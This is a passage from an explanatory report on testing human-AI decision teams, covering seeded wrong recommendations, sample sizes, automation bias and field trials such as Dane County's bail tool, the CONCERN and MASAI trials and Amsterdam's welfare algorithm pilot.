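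Seeding wrong recommendations also helps where an organisation has no agreed right answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares tender evaluation by a person and an AI with evaluation by two people, using 200 synthetic cases. Because there are no right answers to check the decisions against, it uses measures such as consistency and agreement. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower with the AI, which the paper presents as evidence that the new arrangement is no worse. But an evaluator who approved everything the AI proposed would also be very consistent. Including a few dozen tenders with deliberately wrong AI assessments would show whether the evaluators were checking the assessments at all.

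### How many errors to seed

Suppose the bank wants to be confident that its officers miss fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance that they would catch all of *n* seeded errors would be

0.95ⁿ.

If the officers' miss rate were 5%, they would have a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 seeded errors. If they do catch all 59, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. If they miss one, the bank would need 93 seeded errors, with no other misses, to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the officers would have to catch 299 out of 299.

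People often accepted wrong advice in the experiments described earlier, so few officers are likely to pass. In most tests the bank will be estimating a miss rate clearly above zero. If the rate is about 30%, the bank needs 81 seeded errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

These numbers are valid only if each catch is independent of the others, which is rarely true. An officer who understands how the software confuses names will catch every error of that kind, while one who doesn't will miss them all. Suppose ten officers catch all six errors seeded in their cases, 60 in total, and each officer's results have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. The 60 errors then provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones, so a perfect score shows that the miss rate is below about 7%, not 5%. Testing more officers with fewer errors each would help, as would using more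 varied errors.

How thinly should the bank spread the errors? If 1% of the model's recommendations are wrong in daily use, a test that copies this rate needs 5,900 files to include 59 errors. At five minutes a file, the cost depends heavily on the bank's choice:

| Share of files with a seeded error | Files needed for 59 errors | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,900 | 492 hours |
| 5% | 1,180 | 98 hours |
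| 20% | 295 | 25 hours |
| 50% | 118 | 10 hours |

The last row looks like a bargain, but it measures officers in a state of alertness that they will not keep up at work.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Their participants looked for tools among other objects in simulated baggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in 100 did.

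The effect also occurs among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary work of a screening service over several months. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers. In a separate session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed about 12% of the same cancers. A hospital that relied only on the separate session would have underestimated the miss rate by more than half.

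Both experiments concern targets in images, without any advice from an algorithm. The effect on wrong recommendations could be larger or smaller, but there is a similar reason to expect one. An officer who has found four mistakes in the last 20 files expects another and reads closely. After 300 files without a mistake, she has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be correct.

Frequent errors also cause the opposite problem. Bainbridge warned that people come to distrust a machine that keeps failing, so officers in a test with many seeded errors may reject correct recommendations they would normally accept. The test then makes the officers look better at catching errors, and worse at using good advice, than they are.

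The bank can still learn from a cheap test in which one file in five contains an error. If officers miss 40% of the errors, they are unlikely to do better when errors are rare, so the bank can start changing the process without further testing. If they miss only 5%, the bank needs a second test with errors in perhaps 1% or 2% of files. Withholding feedback until the end also helps keep officers from adjusting to the test. Airports, by contrast, give immediate feedback because it trains screeners and keeps the queue moving.

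If inserted targets keep people alert, an organisation might want to continue inserting them after the test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether inserted targets help people find rare real ones, and whether any benefit depends on the feedback. Another of its experiments tests whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the inserted ones. The bank would similarly need to find out whether officers who have practised on confused names become better at noticing an outdated income.

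### A small test with an invented AI

A bank or hospital can run such a test without a finished algorithm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which participants use a system that an unseen person operates. A simpler method is to write the recommendations in advance.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) gave 259 Swedish doctors and medical students a mix of right and wrong recommendations. The researchers first projected 21 photographs of children's eardrums on a screen for 30 seconds each. Participants used their phones to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or holding fluid without acute infection. The distinction matters because doctors who diagnose acute infection too readily also prescribe too many antibiotics.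 Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that they pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 photographs | 64% correct | 75% correct |
| 18 with a correct suggestion | 67% | 83% |
| 3 with a wrong suggestion | 41% | 25% |

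The unaided results in the last two rows are needed to separate the effect of the AI's advice from the difficulty of the photographs. With the AI, participants scored 58 points lower on the three photographs with a wrong suggestion than on the others, but 26 points of that gap existed before the AI gave any advice, because those three were harder. The wrong suggestions lowered scores by 16 points. The researchers note that the difficulty may also have made the suggestions harder to recognise as wrong, which would exaggerate the effect.

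In the published counts of individual answers, participants had been right on their own in 322 of the 777 answers on these three photographs, and they kept the right diagnosis in 148 of those (46%). For the correct suggestions, the counts imply that 78% of final answers were right instead of 83%, so the gain from good advice may be smaller than the table shows.

The study also shows why a combined index is no substitute for separate results. Wrong suggestions clearly misled the most experienced doctors, whose accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%. They were still the most accurate group, but their drop in percentage points was at least as large as any other group's. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that wrong suggestions had not misled these doctors, because their measure of automation bias was 0.9 for this group, below the value of 1 that would indicate harm.

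Participants did not notice the harm. Their average confidence on the three photographs stayed at 3.2 out of 6 after the AI's suggestion, while their accuracy fell by 16 points. A hospital could not have detected the problem by asking them afterwards how sure they felt.

The test is short enough to run in a single staff meeting, and a hospital could use it before choosing a supplier. Its main weakness is that the researchers invented the errors. A real system might fail on other photographs, or show a less confident probability when it does. Three wrong suggestions are also too few to cover the range of possible mistakes. The researchers did not show the photographs twice to a comparison group without AI, so some of the changes could come from seeing them again, although accuracy did not drift over the course of the test. A hospital could fix most of these problems by using 15 or 20 wrong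 suggestions, spreading them over easy and hard photographs, and giving some doctors no AI in the second round.

### Testing human-machine teams in the armed forces

Armed forces have been slow to carry out such tests, even though an operator's mistake can kill people. IDA's *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), an American defence analysis, reported that systems designed to work with people as a team had never gone through test and evaluation.

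Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers usually run an enormous number of trials to cover the situations an AI may meet. This is impossible with human operators, because most systems would get tens of participants at best and each can work through only a few cases. Tests with operators also tend to come late in development, when changing the design is difficult. Simulated operators would solve both problems, but Helmer and colleagues say nobody can yet simulate them in a validated way.

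They add that many designs assume that a person will step in to fix the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check this assumption. Testers also often ignore the chance that a person will overrule a correct choice. As a result, a system that is 95% reliable on its own may do worse in use than one that is 90% reliable. Suppose each system makes 1,000 identifications:

| | System A | System B |
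|---|---|---|
| Right on its own | 950 | 900 |
| Errors that operators correct | 10 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct results that operators overturn | 30 | 10 |
| Right in the end | 930 | 950 |

A buyer who compared only the two algorithms would choose System A. A tester would need to observe the operators to see the difference in final results, and could not reliably detect a difference of two percentage points with a few dozen people handling a few cases each. The tester could much more easily show that operators correct 20% of System A's errors and 60% of System B's. Seeded errors are therefore especially useful when participants are scarce, because they concentrate the test on the decisions where the two systems differ most.

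### Cost, realism and unforeseen failures

AI Frontiers acknowledges that Joint Activity Testing is expensive, slower than automated tests, and hard to design without expertise. Most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, rather than 462. If 25 people judge ten cases each, a test with 12 combinations has about 21 decisions per combination. A measured catch rate of 50% could then reflect a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 71%. A small organisation should therefore test only two or three combinations, with enough decisions in each, starting with the error it fears most.

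The researchers have not shown that joint testing is, as they claim, the only reliable way at present to predict how people and AI will perform together in practice. Neither AI Frontiers nor the university's account of the nurse experiment compares test results with what happened after a system came into use. Such comparisons would be the best evidence for the method, but they are hard to make while so few people study live work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of systems that can carry out tasks for nurses, found 13 reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

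Realism costs money too, and some parts of it matter more than others. Officers in a test should use the real screen, follow the real override rules and have the usual time for each file. A fictitious applicant's name matters less, provided the file looks ordinary. The stakes are the hardest part to copy. Knowing that nobody will lose a home over a test file may make officers less careful, while being watched may make them more careful, and the bank cannot assume that these effects cancel out.

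A deeper objection is that no test can cover every failure. A bank may test its officers with confused names and outdated incomes, then encounter a fault nobody thought of, such as a screen that freezes and shows the previous applicant's score. Morey and Rayo designed their method partly to address this problem. They measure how performance changes as the challenge increases, so that testers can extend the trend to situations they have not tried. If accuracy falls by five points with each step in difficulty, it will probably fall by about five more at the next step. If it has just fallen by 30 points, the bank should not rely on the officers in more difficult situations.

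This works for challenges that differ in degree, but a frozen screen is a different kind of failure and cannot be placed on a scale from easy to hard files. AI Frontiers accepts that every test will miss some vulnerabilities, and warns against only patching the ones found, since a patch can introduce new faults. The researchers recommend that evaluations focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

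The bank can test this ability to some extent. It could divide the faults from its hazard analysis into two groups, show officers examples of only the first group in training, and then plant errors from both groups in the test. Suppose officers catch 80% of the familiar kinds but only 30% of the unfamiliar ones. That would mean the training has taught them a list of known faults, and the 30% is the better guide to how they will cope with the frozen screen. Each kind of fault can be unfamiliar only once, so the bank should save a few for testing the next version of the model.

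## Limited live trials and the decision to deploy

In a limited live trial, reviewers see the algorithm's recommendations on real cases, but the trial runs for a fixed time and covers only some cases, reviewers or sites. The bank's loan officers would decide on loans for people who need the money, with a full queue and a manager who reads their overrides. A laboratory test can only imitate these conditions. A live trial also shows what happens after the decision, such as whether applicants repay or complain.

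Live trials are a poor way to study an algorithm's errors. The bank cannot show officers deliberately wrong recommendations about real applicants unless somebody checks each decision before it goes out. Live trials also need many cases. In the 1,000-case example, the model raised officers' accuracy from 80% to 82%. The bank would need about 6,000 applications with the recommendation and another 6,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. It therefore makes sense to find and fix faults in the laboratory first.

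### Who sees the recommendation

The bank could decide at random, for each application, whether the officer sees the score. Every officer then works both with and without it, so differences between strict and lenient officers largely cancel out. The weakness is spillover, where advice on one case affects decisions on others. An officer who sees the score on half of her files may learn which facts count against an applicant in the model and apply this to the other half. The two groups of decisions then become more alike, and the model's effect looks smaller than it is.

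Randomly assigning individual officers reduces this problem, although colleagues still talk to each other. Randomly assigning whole branches reduces it further, and is often the only option when several people share a decision, as on a hospital ward.

Both alternatives need more cases because decisions by the same officer resemble one another. If 40 officers decide 250 applications each, and the correlation between results from the same officer is 0.02, the 10,000 decisions provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Dividing the same applications among 80 officers would raise the equivalent number to about 2,900.

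A bank that randomly chooses which applications show the score can check for spillover by having a few officers never see it. If they decide differently on applications without a score from officers who see scores on other files, the advice is probably also affecting decisions where it isn't shown.

### What to record and when to stop

The bank should record each recommendation, the final decision, how long it took to make and the outcome. It should also choose one main outcome before the trial starts. If it compares 20 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if the model has no effect.

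Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If the bank tests for a difference five times during the trial and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%. The bank should require stronger evidence to declare success at early checks. It can reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence, since waiting would hurt the applicants.

### The bail trial in Dane County

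Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), randomised by case. At a first court hearing, a judge either releases the defendant without a deposit or sets cash bail. The PSA scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Imai and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describe the trial as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

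Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial:

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 70% | 76% |

They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or sets bail for someone who would have behaved if released. Selective labels make it impossible to count the second kind of error directly, but the random draw still shows how much the tool changes it. The reasoning is easiest to follow with loans:

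| Per 1,000 applicants | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Granted and repaid | 650 | 672 |
| Granted and defaulted | 50 | 48 |
| Refused | 300 | 280 |

Because the draw makes the two groups alike, about the same number of people in each would repay a loan if they got one. Officers who saw the score lent to 22 more of the people who would repay, so they must have wrongly refused 22 fewer. They also made two fewer loans that failed. The score therefore prevented 24 errors, even though nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. This holds if the score affects repayment only through the officer's decision.

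In Dane County the tool never decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put limits on how well it would have done. In cases where the PSA was hidden from the judge, it recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and release for 89 people for whom the judge set bail. Court records show what the 195 did after release. If 5% of them, about 10, were arrested for a violent crime, the same rate as in the whole trial, the tool would have been right about those 10 and wrong about the other 185. Nobody knows what the 89 would have done without bail, but even if the tool was right about all of them, its 185 errors would be 86 more than the judge's.

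Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge, and would have made more errors overall in predicting violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if one unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the tool, was also harsher than the judge.

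This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most bail judges in another city did worse than an algorithm. But they compared the judges and the algorithm at the same cut-off, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, with a much stricter cut-off than the judge's. The PSA might have done better with a more lenient cut-off.

The Dane County result has other limits. The analysis treats bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave if released, even if bail would not have prevented it. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so spillover may have hidden some of its effect. The small effect is consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

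The county decided to deploy the PSA before the study's final results were available. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would provide the PSA in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the study's results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

### A warning system based on nurses' concerns

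The CONCERN trial tested an early warning system for hospital patients whose condition may be getting worse. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and at unusual times. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system turns these patterns into an hourly risk score, which the care team sees as green, yellow or red. The system thus shares what nurses have noticed with colleagues who might otherwise not know.

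The researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55% of patients in units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The American Medical Informatics Association adds that stays were more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

The trial's best-known result is a 35.6% lower risk of death. Liu specifies that this is the instantaneous risk, meaning the risk at any given moment among patients still in hospital. The raw death rates differ by 42%. The two percentages may differ partly because shorter stays leave less time to die in hospital, which lowers the raw rate but not the instantaneous risk. Counting deaths soon after discharge would be a useful check.

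This is strong evidence for using the system in similar hospitals, but not for warning systems in general. NEJM Clinician notes that systems based on vital signs and similar measurements have had mixed results. The death rates also do not show how staff responded when the score was wrong. A misleading green label could have delayed care for some patients even though fewer died overall.

### Fewer readings without more missed cancers

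In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. The final results appeared in January 2026. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening this way reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. According to ecancer, the rate of false positives was no higher.

Screening can detect cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancer, which takes up to two years to measure. The rates reported earlier, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, imply about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11. But when a change saves nearly half of the work, it is sensible to require only that the new arrangement be no worse, within a margin.

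Some secondary results also favoured the AI group. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that this group had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers. Such results are based on even fewer cases than the main outcome, so they are weaker evidence.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check algorithm more thoroughly than most cities do, but still found serious problems when it used the algorithm on live cases. Smart Check used 15 facts about each welfare applicant to select applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified and no bias against vulnerable groups.

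The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its results, found that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged by this version. The city then gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, and most of this difference disappeared.

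The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*) therefore stated that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

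The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and contradicted both claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €535,000 on it.

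The model's cut-off of 0.56 was part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. If the true shares were 50% and 7% and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to only about a 9% chance that a real applicant deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

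Chance may have contributed to the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 44 of the women and 36 of the men. That is 22% more women than men, but chance alone would often produce a difference that large. To detect it reliably, the city would have needed about 7,500 people of each sex. A pilot of this size could not have settled whether the model was discriminating, and the project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that it was not.

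The pilot also lacked a good comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications. The accounts may differ because, according to the register, staff checked applications after the model had labelled them. Such checks cannot show what staff would have decided alone. The register also lists instructions and training against automation bias, but does not say how many wrong flags staff caught.

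Some people opposed the pilot regardless of its results. A council representing welfare recipients called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. The people in a pilot therefore risk being discriminated against before anyone can detect it. A smaller pilot exposes fewer people to that risk, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

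### Deployment criteria set in advance

The four criteria below are a synthesis of the research, not a published standard. The figures are examples for a bank.

| Criterion | The bank's rule | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Better baseline | Final decisions are at least as good as those of the officers alone and of the model alone | Live trial |
| Minimum where the model is wrong | Officers correct at least half of the errors that they would have avoided alone | Seeded errors |
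| Useful overrides | Overrides do better than the same number chosen at random at similar scores | Outcomes of overrides |
| Affected groups | Wrongful refusals do not rise by more than one percentage point in any group | Live trial |

The officers in the 1,000-case example would fail the first two rules because they did worse than the model alone and resisted only 30% of the wrong recommendations they could have corrected. If the law requires a person to decide, the bank can use the officers alone as its baseline, but it should still report how much accuracy it gives up.

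The bank should base the minimum in the second rule on how much harm it is prepared to accept. If the model would make 500 errors a year that officers would have avoided alone, and the bank will tolerate 250 of them, officers have to correct at least half. The bank should apply the rule to the lower end of the confidence interval for the correction rate, because when a small test measures 55%, the true rate could easily be 40%.

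For the fourth rule, the bank must choose the groups and the measure before it sees any results. In tests, Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, which suggests bias against the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It did not check for bias between parents and other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between them.

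Published guidance, including Green's proposal and the requirements behind Joint Activity Testing, covers parts of this list. For the PSA in another county, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommend clarifying the procedure for overrides and monitoring how they affect decisions. The CONSORT guidelines, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, have extensions for AI and for trials that randomise whole sites. Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, uses them to report the CONCERN trial.

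Setting the criteria early matters because people become attached to a project. Some of Amsterdam's team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The extra time might have been worthwhile, but without criteria set in advance, a team can keep asking for more time instead of accepting that the project has failed.

### Responses to a failed test

The easiest response is to change the display or the order of steps. For example, the bank could show identifying details beside the score, or have officers decide before they see the score.

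The bank can also train its staff with feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that learning the right answer after each case helps people assess both their own accuracy and the AI's. Loans take years to repay, so the bank would have to use past applications whose outcomes are known. Feedback doesn't always work, however, as Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study with nurses and physicians showed.

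If the officers and the model are good at different cases, the bank can split the work between them. MASAI did this with mammograms. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the best way to do it in Dane County, using new arrests as the outcome. Their rule would show the PSA only for defendants who have fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, as well as a warning about violence. This would lower the error rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA. A court would need to confirm the result on new cases, because a rule usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

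Removing either the people or the algorithm is a more drastic response, though Vaccaro and colleagues' average results support it. In the 1,000-case example, the bank would make the most correct decisions by using the model alone in ordinary times and the officers alone in the recession. An organisation may still have reasons other than accuracy to keep its reviewers.

The last option is not to deploy, which also has consequences because the old process continues. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. One of the model's developers called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city had good reason to stop the pilot, but its measurements also gave it a reason to improve the manual process.

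After any change, the bank has to repeat the test with new files. If a bad process has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, so the bank should also limit the number of attempts.

### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular model, staff and mix of cases. Hall notes that MASAI used version 1.7.0 of its software. A clinic that installs a later version cannot assume the same results, although the trial still gives it some reason for confidence.

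A more accurate model can make final decisions worse. Suppose the old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all of them about self-employed applicants. Officers have learned to check these files and catch 40 of the errors, so ten remain. The new model makes 30 errors, spread across all kinds of applicants. If officers catch six of them, 24 remain.

The bank can choose the new test based on what changed. After a small update, it can run both versions of the model on past cases and look at the recommendations that differ. If the updated model makes different kinds of errors, the bank needs to test officers again with seeded errors. It also needs to do this when many officers are new, when it shortens the time for each file or changes its bonuses, and when it begins lending to a group that is rare in the model's data. A new live trial is worthwhile if the change could affect how officers work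 in ways a laboratory test would miss.

Some changes, such as a loss of skill or a worsening economy, happen too gradually for anyone to notice. The bank can watch for these by continuing to hide the score on a small random share of applications. If it handles 50,000 a year, hiding the score on 2% would give it 1,000 unaided decisions to compare with the rest. Dane County gave up this kind of comparison when it began providing the PSA in every eligible case.
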